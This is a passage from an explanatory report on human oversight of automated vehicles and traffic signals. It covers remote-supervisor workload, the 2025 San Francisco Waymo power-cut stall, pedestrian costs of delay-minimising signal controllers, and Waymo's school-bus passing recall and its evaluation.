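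Later evidence supports Bainbridge's argument mainly for thinking skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their hand-flying had held up fairly well, but many had trouble recognising an instrument failure or keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. A remote supervisor's work depends largely on thinking skills like these.

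The best-known death linked to these limits involved a supervisor inside the car. In March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at night with an employee in the driver's seat to watch the road. The car's software detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee had been looking at her phone until about a second before the car killed Herzberg. The NTSB named the employee's distraction as the probable cause and criticised Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about complacency. Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one a few months before the crash.

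Driverless taxi companies have largely avoided the decline in vigilance by having remote staff answer requests for help from the cars instead of watching them. But a car sends no request when its software makes an error it does not detect. If the software has not recognised a pedestrian, a supervisor who waits for requests will not learn of the danger in time.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

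Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University developed a measure called fan-out in the early 2000s to estimate how many robots one person can handle. If a vehicle runs unaided for a time $T_u$ and then needs help for a time $T_h$, the number is

$$N=\frac{T_u}{T_h}+1$$

Suppose a taxi runs for 30 minutes between requests and each request takes a minute. While one taxi runs unaided, the supervisor has time to help 30 others, so one person can supervise $N=31$ taxis. If a city-wide event cuts the 30 minutes to 3, $N$ falls to 4, and a company staffed for normal conditions would need almost eight times as many supervisors.

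Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that no two vehicles need help at the same time. If the intervals between requests and the time needed to handle each one vary randomly around the same averages (a standard queueing model with exponential times), the average wait on an ordinary day is about 4 minutes for a supervisor with 31 taxis and about 45 seconds for one with 15.

Pooling supervisors makes waits much shorter. When 70 supervisors share 2,170 taxis, there are still 31 taxis per supervisor, but the average wait falls below half a minute because any free supervisor can take the next request. Waymo uses this kind of pool.

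The calculation also leaves out the time people need to understand a scene they have not been following. When Cummings and Paul Mitchell included such delays in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2008), their estimates of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67%. The estimate fell by 36% even for highly automated drones that needed a person only for exceptions.

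Drones can't wait as long for help as taxis can. If one pilot supervised 20 drones, as Amazon once planned, and a sudden storm meant they all needed a one-minute decision at once, the last drone would wait 19 minutes in the air. Each drone therefore has to be able to divert or land without the pilot.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and many Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there.

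Waymo explained the cause three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day and sent a "concentrated spike" of requests. A backlog formed, some replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The sensors and driving software had apparently not broken down.

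Waymo at first refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company for doing so, according to The Voice of San Francisco. There were 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, and city officials said each lasted at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, appears to have misread this figure as the number of cars, since it describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Waymo told The Voice that just over 800 cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once.

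People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters found their routes to two fires blocked, including the one at the substation. Emergency staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

Fan-out, the number of cars one agent can support, shows how such a backlog can grow. If each car goes 3 minutes between requests and each answer takes a minute, one agent could support four cars, and 70 agents could support 280. If 800 cars needed them at once, the agents would take 11.4 minutes to answer every car, and each request would wait about 7.4 minutes. Halving the number of cars to 400 would cut the wait by more than three-quarters, to about 1.7 minutes.

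But Waymo's own totals suggest a much lighter average load. Seven thousand crossings in 11 hours is about 11 a minute, so 11 agents could have kept up even if every crossing had taken a minute of someone's time. A shortage of staff over the whole day therefore doesn't explain the backlog. The requests may have come in bursts or taken much longer than a minute each, or most of the 70 agents may have been busy with other cities or not certified for this type of request. Waymo described a spike, which suggests bursts, and its staff told the city's supervisors that the cars coped in the early stages and that the delays grew in the evening. A minute-by-minute count of requests would settle the question, but Waymo has not published one.

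Gridlock probably made the backlog last longer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noted in a piece for Stanford CIS that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car can't act on an agent's answer if the car blocking it is still waiting for one, so agents may have to clear cars in a particular order. A system that handles each car separately can't work out that order.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars seemed to reflect an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The evidence mostly supports him. Waymo could have stopped accepting trips in the area as soon as replies slowed. It told the supervisors that it had wanted riders to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power were too optimistic. Those are reasonable grounds for finishing trips already under way, but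 weaker grounds for starting new ones. The software also contributed, because its designers had made the cars depend on a human check that could not keep pace with the fleet.

Driverless cars have continued to obstruct emergency crews. Moon (2026) reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that in July 2026 NHTSA said it had found a pattern of such interference and demanded that the cars' makers solve it.

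### Designs that keep the queue short

Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This prevents requests to remote supervisors, which does more good than answering them faster. It also removes a human check, so Waymo should compare near misses at dark junctions before and after the change.

An operator could keep a person involved by letting one decision cover many cars. A supervisor who has confirmed that the traffic signals in a district are out could instruct every car there to treat the affected junctions as four-way stops. The cars would then send requests only about junctions with something else unusual, such as an officer directing traffic. A mistaken instruction would affect every car in the district, so a second person should confirm it.

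Zoox monitors how busy its staff are in real time, and if they are overloaded it brings in more people, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Of the measures in the seven replies, this deals most directly with the fan-out problem. It works best if the company sets the trigger in advance, for example by suspending new trips in a district when the average wait there exceeds 30 seconds. The trigger has to come early because cars already in the district will still need help.

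Emergency calls need their own staff so that a fire crew facing a blocked street does not have to compete with hundreds of routine requests. Waymo told the city that it had since trained more hotline dispatchers and begun to sort problems by priority.

Work schedules differ widely. May Mobility gives its agents a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. Mackworth's watchers got worse at watching within an hour, so even May Mobility's 75-minute stretches would be too long for continuous watching, though they are easier to defend for people who answer separate questions.

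Practice is the best available answer to Bainbridge's problem. Waymo trains agents on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months, and May Mobility turns badly handled sessions into simulations. Airport security goes further by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners check during normal work. A drone operator could similarly insert simulated faults into its supervisors' displays. This would give the supervisors practice and measure how many faults they miss, but their commands during the test would have to be kept from reaching a real drone.

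## Unintended outcomes in urban traffic control

Runtime monitors and remote supervisors look for machines that are failing or stuck, but a traffic signal can cause harm while working as its designers intended. A signal that saves drivers time by making pedestrians wait two minutes breaks no written limit. Because the signal never shows conflicting greens, the conflict monitor does not alert anyone.

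Unintended outcomes in urban traffic control usually result from the quantity that the software minimises. A city wants people to travel safely, quickly and fairly, but a controller needs a number that it can recalculate every few seconds. Most detectors register vehicles, so that number is usually vehicle delay. Engineers call such a substitute a proxy objective. Outcomes that the proxy does not measure can get worse while the proxy improves.

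### How a controller chooses green times

Adaptive controllers differ in detail, but most repeat four steps:

1. Detectors pick up approaching vehicles, and a push-button registers that someone wants to cross.
2. Software estimates the queue on each approach and predicts how it will grow or shrink.
3. It compares possible green times by the total delay, number of stops or queue length that each would produce.
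4. It applies the best one and starts again.

SCOOT, developed in Britain, and SCATS, developed in Sydney, collect detector data from across a network, adjust the timings of neighbouring junctions together and send the new settings to each junction. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a central failure can disrupt this coordination over a large area. Surtrac, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, has no central computer. According to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*, a computer at each junction revises its timing every second and passes information to its neighbours.

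Max-pressure control, which Al Asif and colleagues review, is even simpler. In its basic form, the controller takes the number of cars waiting to make each movement through the junction and subtracts the number queued on the road ahead. The difference is called the pressure, and the movement with the highest pressure gets the green light. If 12 northbound cars are waiting and 10 are queued on the road ahead, the pressure is 2. If 6 eastbound cars are waiting and the road ahead is empty, the pressure is 6, so the eastbound cars go first.

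With reinforcement learning, traffic signal software learns to choose phases by trying out timings in a simulated junction, rather than by following a rule written by a programmer. It receives a score after each choice, often the negative of the delay, and gradually comes to favour choices that score well. If the score omits pedestrians, nothing in the training discourages long waits for them.

SCOOT and SCATS have run real junctions for decades. Surtrac started at nine Pittsburgh junctions in 2012 and had reached 50 by 2018, with funding for 150 more, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018). Adaptive control is still uncommon in the United States, where one engineer quoted in Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?* estimated that 4 to 5% of signals use it.

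Most published results for reinforcement learning come from simulation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) reports average delays 11 to 32% lower than with optimised conventional control at one simulated junction, but concludes that several problems remain before such controllers are ready for use on real roads. One is traffic demand unlike any in the training set, which *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) also identifies as a key obstacle.

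Google's Project Green Light is in use but does not control traffic signals. It uses phone location data to infer how a junction's lights are timed, then recommends small changes, which a city engineer accepts or rejects. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) lists 18 cities, and Vancouver began a pilot in July 2026.

### A crossing on a main road

In an example with invented figures, 900 vehicles an hour use a road with a signalled pedestrian crossing, and 120 people an hour want to cross. Each Walk signal stops traffic for 24 seconds, and people can start crossing during the first 10 seconds. The controller decides only how often to show Walk.

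If vehicles arrive at a steady rate $q$, leave the queue at rate $s$ and face a red of length $r$, the total delay from one red is

$$\frac{q\,r^2}{2(1-q/s)}$$

With $q=0.25$ and $s=1$ vehicle per second, this is 96 vehicle-seconds for each Walk. A pedestrian who arrives at a random moment in a cycle of $C$ seconds waits on average $(C-10)^2/2C$ seconds. The table gives hourly totals in person-minutes, based on 1.2 people per vehicle.

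| Time between Walk signals | 60 s | 90 s | 120 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average delay per vehicle | 6.4 s | 4.3 s | 3.2 s |
| Average wait per pedestrian | 20.8 s | 35.6 s | 50.4 s |
| Total, vehicle occupants only | 115 | **77** → see 120 s | **58** |
| Total, pedestrians weighted equally | 157 | **148** | 158 |
| Total, pedestrians weighted double | **199** | 219 | 259 |

The totals that each objective favours are in bold. In the row for vehicle occupants, the 90-second cycle does better than the 60-second cycle, and the 120-second cycle, marked by the arrow, does better than both. A controller that counts only vehicles would therefore choose the longest cycle allowed. Compared with the 60-second cycle, this would save each driver about 3 seconds and make each pedestrian wait about 30 seconds longer.

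Weighting everyone's time equally leads to the 90-second cycle, and giving pedestrians double weight leads to the 60-second one. The cycle drops from 120 to 90 seconds at a pedestrian weight of about 0.65, and from 90 to 60 seconds at about 1.3. Counting pedestrians correctly matters as much as the weight, because about four people arrive during a 120-second cycle but the button registers a single request. A controller that gave everyone equal weight but counted only a quarter of the pedestrians would return to the 120-second cycle.

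In *Whose Time Do Traffic Signals Save?*, transport researcher David Levinson (2026) estimated the same trade-off for real junctions. He put the average delay at 168 Sydney junctions at 39.8 seconds per pedestrian crossing, assuming everyone waits for Walk, and 10.4 seconds per vehicle. He then modelled a change that aimed to show Walk within 30 seconds of the first request. Across 95 junctions, it saved 440 pedestrian-hours and added 886 vehicle-hours. At 1.2 people per vehicle, the change is worthwhile only if a minute of pedestrian waiting counts more than 2.42 times as much as a minute in a vehicle.

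Reasonable people could choose a weight on either side of 2.42. Pedestrians may wait in the rain while drivers sit in heated cars, but vehicles passed through these junctions about 14 times as often as pedestrians crossed. The choice is avoidable at some junctions, though. Levinson (2026) reports in *Measuring Pedestrian Delay in Sydney from Signal Data* that at 29 of the 95 junctions the earlier Walk reduced delay for both groups, because it also gave some drivers an earlier green.

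Simulations support the view that the problem comes more from the objective than from adaptive control itself. In *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller that accounted for both vehicles and pedestrians was compared with a fixed timing plan. At the highest reported demand, it cut average waits from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles and from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians. However, a fixed plan is easier to beat than a good adaptive system.

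### Long waits and crossing on red

Long waits at traffic lights become a safety problem when pedestrians give up and cross on red. Miladi, Waygood and colleagues (2025), in *Distractions or long waits?*, observed pedestrians at 24 junctions in Montreal and Quebec City and found that they were considerably less likely to cross on red when the wait was under 30 seconds. People who looked at the traffic were more likely to cross illegally, presumably because they were looking for a gap. The study accounted for features such as junction size and speed limit, but because it compared different junctions, it cannot prove that shortening the wait at one of them would change behaviour there.

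Crossing on red also distorts the measurements. Levinson's figure for the average wait in Sydney falls from 39.8 seconds to 29.8 when he allows for people who don't wait for the Walk signal. A city that tracked only the time people spend at the kerb would record an improvement if more of them gave up waiting and walked into traffic. It needs to measure how long people would wait if they obeyed the signal, and count violations separately.

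Software that controls traffic signals to minimise vehicle delay could remove time that protects pedestrians and record the change as a gain in efficiency. HealthDay's *Seven seconds can protect pedestrians at intersections* (2025), which covers a study in the journal *Nature Cities*, reports that pedestrian injuries fell by 33% at some New York crossings after the city gave pedestrians a seven-second head start over turning vehicles.

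### Effects beyond the junction

A junction's detectors cannot track a car that turns off to avoid the queue. If drivers take a residential street instead, the main road's figures improve while traffic on the residential street increases. Futurism reports that engineers had to set signals by hand to keep commuters out of residential areas and to give priority to bus routes, which Green Light's recommendations did not account for.

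Speeding up traffic can also attract more drivers. In a University of Parma simulation described in Head Topics' *Longer Red Lights Could Push Commuters Toward Sustainable Transport, Study Suggests*, giving cars more green time attracted drivers until congestion got worse. A trial lasting a few weeks would probably be too short to show this, because people take time to change how they travel.

A fall in total delay can hide a shift in delay from one neighbourhood to another. If 1,000 drivers on a main road each save 5 seconds a day and 100 drivers on a side street each lose 30, total delay still falls by 2,000 seconds a day.

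Measuring total or average vehicle delay also hides delays to buses and ambulances. A controller that delays a bus by 20 seconds to save 25 cars one second each records a net gain of 5 vehicle-seconds. But if the bus carries 40 passengers and each car carries an average of 1.2 people, travelers lose a net 770 person-seconds. Delaying an ambulance by a minute among 10,000 vehicles raises the average delay by only 0.006 seconds, which is too little to notice.

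Failed detectors cause harm more slowly. A loop stuck in the "on" position reports a permanent queue, so the controller gives green time to an empty lane. A dead loop reports no queue, so drivers may wait until a timer triggers a green light. The fault can last for months because the lights still change in a legal order. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former chief of streets, writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that some of Green Light's suggested improvements turned out to come from broken detectors or wrongly configured plans.

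### How cities look for side effects

Many modern controllers log every change of light and every detector signal to the nearest tenth of a second. Automated signal performance measures are programs that turn these logs into reports, such as how often a queue fails to clear in one green or what share of vehicles arrive on green. They can flag a detector that has registered nothing all day. They can also measure the time from the first button press to the Walk signal without new equipment.

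Traffic-signal logs don't record how many people were waiting, but the time until the first button press can be used to estimate how often people arrive. If people arrive independently at a rate $\lambda$, the average time until the first arrival is $1/\lambda$. For example, if the first press comes an average of 15 seconds after the last Walk signal ended, about four people are arriving per minute. In *Estimating Pedestrian Flows and Signal Delay from Sydney Traffic-Signal Event Histories*, Levinson (2026) adjusted such estimates with manual and video counts, because people arrive in groups and some never press the button. He applied the method to one day in September 2018 and estimated about 332,000 crossings and 3,700 pedestrian-hours of waiting at 174 junctions. The method fails when a button sticks, because the log then shows requests that nobody made.

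Cameras can detect near misses, which the signal's log omits. Analysts commonly use two measures to identify them. Time to collision is how long two road users have before they collide if neither changes course, so a car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a pedestrian 20 metres away has 2 seconds. Post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) proposes logging an event when time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds or post-encroachment time falls below 1.5 seconds, and extending the pedestrian green if it is active.

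Video combined with the signal log also shows when pedestrians were in the road at the wrong time. In research for the Utah Department of Transportation, pedestrians were in the crosswalk for at least five seconds while conflicting traffic had a green light about 5 to 6% of the time. That figure could include slow walkers, who need a longer crossing time, as well as people who ignored the signal, who may need a shorter wait.

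A city needs comparison sites to find out whether new timings caused an improvement. Suppose average delay falls by 15% at the retimed junctions, but also falls by 5% at similar junctions whose timings did not change, because schools have closed for the summer. The new timings then account for only about 10 points. Comparison sites also guard against crediting the new timings with a recovery that would have happened anyway, since cities tend to retime junctions after an unusually bad period and some of those junctions would have improved without the change.

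Residents are often the first to notice unintended effects. Pedestrians in Pittsburgh reported longer waits under Surtrac, although cars idled less. Popular Science attributed the longer waits to cameras aimed mainly at vehicles. Carnegie Mellon later upgraded the system at the city's request, and the *Surtrac 2.0* project description promised significantly longer crossing times and better performance monitoring. In Prague, where one crossing shows green for barely four seconds after nearly two minutes of red, the road authority logs complaints, checks the traffic on site and requests a change if it finds the complaint justified, according to iDNES.cz's *Krátké intervaly na přechodech. Co radí odborníci?* Complaints can reveal a harm that nobody thought to measure, but they are a poor measure of how common a problem is, since some people complain far more readily than others.

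### Field results from 2025 and 2026

Boston has published the most informative recent figures. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops on average at newly retimed junctions. The city worked with INRIX, a traffic analytics company, so the result doesn't depend on Google's assessment. However, the city is a customer reporting on its own project, and the announcement doesn't mention comparison sites or pedestrian waits.

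Franklin-Hodge later gave a similar average of 13% but added that Boston had reversed the changes at about a third of locations, where they brought no improvement or made things worse. If the average leaves those locations out, the gain across everything the city tried would be closer to 9%. The reversals are also a good sign, because they mean someone checked the results. Franklin-Hodge warns that an improvement at one junction could move queues to one with less room for them.

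Other claims are harder to assess. In England's Tees Valley, software that predicts congestion adjusts 196 sets of signals. tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb*, citing the BBC, reports the local authority's claim that drivers saved about 5,000 hours in a year at six busy sites. If 20,000 vehicles a day used each site, that would be 0.4 seconds per vehicle. The published savings cover only drivers. The Chinese state media report *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (People's Daily Online, 2026) credits AI signals at 19 Beijing junctions with a fall of about 19% in a congestion index.

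None of these three results is an independent evaluation, and none shows how pedestrians were affected. There is better evidence about pedestrians from an older, simpler change in Sydney, which cut the maximum signal cycle in its city centre from 110 seconds to 90 in January 2018. Better Streets' *Green Lights More Often*, based on government documents that the campaign group obtained, reports that pedestrian waits fell by at least 18% at every measured site and that buses ran as fast as before or faster on most streets. A fall of about 18% is expected, since the cycle itself became 18% shorter. The group wants shorter cycles elsewhere and chose which findings to highlight, but the measurements came from the transport agency.

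### Who chooses the outcomes, and who goes uncounted

When a controller weighs groups' interests against each other, benefits to a large group can outweigh even severe harm to a small one. Cities therefore also set fixed limits that the controller must not violate. Boston gives people at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot road regardless of traffic, which is enough for someone walking at 2.25 feet per second. Such limits matter most to slow walkers. *Current pedestrian crossing times "unrealistic" for many with mobility challenges* (O'Rourke, 2025) reports a British finding that only 1.5% of older adults with limited mobility comfortably walk fast enough for normal crossing times.

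A maximum wait is another useful limit because operators can check it automatically from the logs, but choosing the number is a political decision. According to MustShareNews' *Gerald Giam asks if crossing wait times can be reduced*, a Singapore minister told parliament in March 2026 that the median wait for pedestrians was 120 seconds and the longest 140, but that it was under 60 on the "friendly streets" that the government is extending to every town. An engineer can calculate how much a 60-second limit would delay drivers and buses, but elected officials have to decide whether to accept that delay. Residents can challenge the decision only if the city publishes the waits.

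Before choosing its measures, a city could list everyone who uses the junction and check which detector, if any, registers each of them. Vehicle counts leave out people on foot and treat a full bus as one car. Button logs miss anyone who cannot reach the button or doesn't press it, and phone data miss people who carry no phone. All of these sources miss people who stopped going to the shop across the road because crossing was too hard, and only a survey of nearby residents would find them.

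## Case study: robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on its side, extended. From 2025 into 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed such buses in Atlanta and Austin, partly because of a feature meant to keep traffic moving. No injuries are known to have resulted.

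### From a television report to a recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta, to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away past its left side. On the way it passed close to students who were getting off, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The local station WXIA-TV aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, citing only a media report. The agency thought similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

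According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Austin's school district fitted all its buses with stop-arm cameras in 2016. The cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses 19 times between the first week of classes in August and 19 November. In one case, a student was still in the road.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school*). In the email *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Topka, the head of NHTSA's defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had a software fix and whether it would file a recall. A district spokesperson said Waymo refused to stop (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school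 buses*, 2025).

Waymo did file a recall, on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. Its account of the flaw in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) has four steps:

1. The car slows or stops for a bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicts what the vehicles around it intend to do.
3. From these predictions, it concludes that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
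4. A feature designed to keep the car out of the way of priority vehicles makes it drive on.

The feature in step 4 had been in the software for some time, but Waymo attributed the flaw to a release of 20 August 2025, which changed the predictions in step 2 and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The first case Waymo traced to the flaw was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, engineers investigating a rise in the rate of such events found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and every affected car had it by 17 November. The recall three weeks later put a description of the flaw on the public record but did not change how the cars drove, because they already had the fix.

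### Violations after the fix

Waymo said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. The district disputed this and told NHTSA of five incidents in November that came after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the update went out in stages between 5 and 17 November and some of the cars may not have received it yet. Later cases are harder to attribute to the staged rollout. Austin's count reached 20 by 1 December and 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

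The best-documented case happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather. A bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped for students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three vehicles then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

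These details come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not yet give a cause or explain why the agent got the answer wrong. The passing vehicles may have blocked the camera's view, or the agent may have looked while the strobing lights were momentarily dark, but both are guesses. The NTSB is also investigating a pass on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026).

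On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked. It said it did so because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Opening a query does not mean that NHTSA has found that the remedy failed. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying that it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026".

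### Drift or an older defect

If Waymo's account is right, the August release caused drift, because the cars became worse at a task after their software changed. Waymo's engineers noticed a rising rate, which supports this. But the recalled release cannot explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* reports six cases in Atlanta since May 2025, three months before the release existed. Austin's count also starts in August, when few cars could have been running the new version.

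Waymo linked 12 citations to the flaw, all dated between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 20 by 1 December, so either at least eight of those had a different cause, or Waymo had not yet worked out what caused them.

Most likely, an older weakness made the cars pass stopped buses occasionally, and the August release made it worse. The school calendar complicates this inference. Few school buses run in June and July, so any version of the software would have passed more of them in September than in July. To separate the effect of the release from that of the calendar, Waymo would have to divide the number of passes by the number of stopped buses its cars met. It reported "increased rates" without stating the denominator.

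A more direct test would be to replay the Atlanta case from May and check whether the same feature made the car drive on. NHTSA asked for much of the information needed for this test on 3 December 2025. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers incidents over the previous three years, the software version in each, and relevant design changes since March 2020. Waymo's answers are not in the public record.

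The January case seems to involve yet another fault. The recalled software moved the car forward because it determined that the car was in the way. On East Oltorf Street, the car remained stopped and requested help, apparently because it could not determine whether the signals were active. Fixing the recalled software's fault would not have prevented the January incident.

### Monitors that could have caught it

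A detector of unfamiliar inputs probably would not have caught the recalled flaw. School buses are common, and the cars had already begun to yield to them before the software wrongly chose to stop yielding.

A runtime monitor might have prevented this failure by requiring the car, after yielding to a school bus, to stay still until the bus's lights had been off and its stop arm folded for, say, two seconds. The monitor would need three signals: whether the vehicle is a school bus, whether its red lights are flashing, and where its stop arm is. The car seems to have had at least some of this information, since it yielded. The monitor would also have to override the feature that keeps the car out of the way. Waymo's fix did something similar inside the driving software, by no longer ranking that feature above staying stopped. A separate monitor would have the advantage of remaining in place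 after the next change to the predictions.

The same monitor could have failed on 12 January, because it would have used the same cameras that had given the car inconclusive images. To reduce that risk, Waymo's software could act on an agent's "Yes" at once, but on a "No" only if a second agent also answers "No" and the car has detected no red light for several seconds. A wrong "Yes" briefly delays some drivers, while a wrong "No" may send a car toward a child. Two agents looking at the same obstructed picture may make the same mistake, so a signal from another source would be better. A bus could broadcast a short radio message whenever its stop arm is out, although every bus would need a transmitter.

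The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that passing vehicles prompted the car's question, whereas the NTSB gives only the order of events. If the newspaper is right, other drivers' violations contributed to the software's uncertainty about whether the bus was loading, and designers should give other drivers' behaviour little or no weight in this situation.

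Fleet monitoring worked in Waymo's case, but slowly. The company approved the fix 38 days after the first case it later traced to the flaw, and took another 18 days to install it across the fleet. A staged rollout might have shortened the delay if Waymo had measured each stage in encounters with school buses. A stage measured in miles can be long and still include few such encounters, especially in summer.

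Waymo could also have reduced the danger while its engineers worked. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria an operator should use to stand down when it has proof that its software is breaking the rules of the road, and notes that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars. The Austin district's request was costly because it asked Waymo to suspend service for a total of more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo later suspended its freeway trips over incidents that injured nobody, and it has not explained why 19 passes of school buses in one city did not justify a similar restriction. A limit set before launch, such as three confirmed passes in a month, would have made the decision depend less on the cost of stopping.

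### Who saw it first

It is unclear from the public record whether outsiders noticed the problem before Waymo did. Waymo's field monitoring found the case of 22 September without a citation, but the recall report gives the date of the event, not the date anyone at Waymo reviewed it. NHTSA asked Waymo how it first learned of each incident. The school districts have records of passes from before 22 September, and NHTSA acted because of a media report.

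Outsiders are likely to detect these violations well because stop-arm cameras are designed to record them, however the car's software interprets the scene. In the car's own log, the same event may look like a normal stop followed by a normal departure. There is no collision, perhaps no hard braking, and in the recalled flaw the software did not register the uncertainty that would trigger a request for help. If the software misreads the bus's lights, a search of the logs for violations will miss the case because the logs contain the same error.

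Bus cameras cover only the buses that carry them. DeKalb County, which includes part of Waymo's Atlanta service area, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had received no reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses. That could mean the cars stopped as required, or that violations went unrecorded. An operator could fill the gap by having people review a random sample of its cars' encounters with school buses, or by matching its logs with the districts' video. Waymo and the Austin school district have since collected data on bus light patterns, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

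### Evidence that a fix works

Austin's published counts allow a rough test of the November fix. The school weeks in this table are estimates that leave out holidays, and the last row relies on Waymo's statement.

| Period in Austin | School weeks | Passes or citations | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| August to 19 November 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
| 20 November 2025 to mid-January 2026 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |
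| April to early November 2026 | 20 | 0 | below 0.15 |

If the fix had changed nothing, the expected number of passes in the second period would have been about seven. Chance alone would produce five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so these figures cannot show whether the fix helped. If Waymo had more cars in the city by January, the fix may have helped more than the figures suggest.

The third period is much more encouraging, with 20 weeks and no citations. By the rule of three, that puts the weekly rate below 0.15 with 95% confidence, about a tenth of the rate in autumn 2025. If the cameras were still running and the district was still issuing citations, something improved a great deal. But the improvement came after March, so it is evidence for whatever Waymo changed later, not for the remedy NHTSA is examining.

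NHTSA's statement about the majority of incidents is harder to interpret. The two districts had recorded 25 passes by 19 November 2025. If NHTSA's total includes all of them, it must also include more than 25 later ones, but published reports identify only six or seven. The rest might come from Waymo's own records or from other cities. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA's form lists only eight Austin citations and keeps Waymo's count and the total confidential, so outsiders can't check the statement. Even if most incidents came after the fix, the rate may not have risen, because the fleet had grown and Waymo presumably searched its records more thoroughly once a regulator was asking.

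The number of stopped buses the cars encountered is missing, though NHTSA requested it for every vehicle. With that number, the rule of three gives a target. Showing that cars pass the bus in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters takes 30,000 encounters without a pass. If the cars in one city met 100 stopped buses a day, that would take 300 school days, or more than a year and a half of classes.

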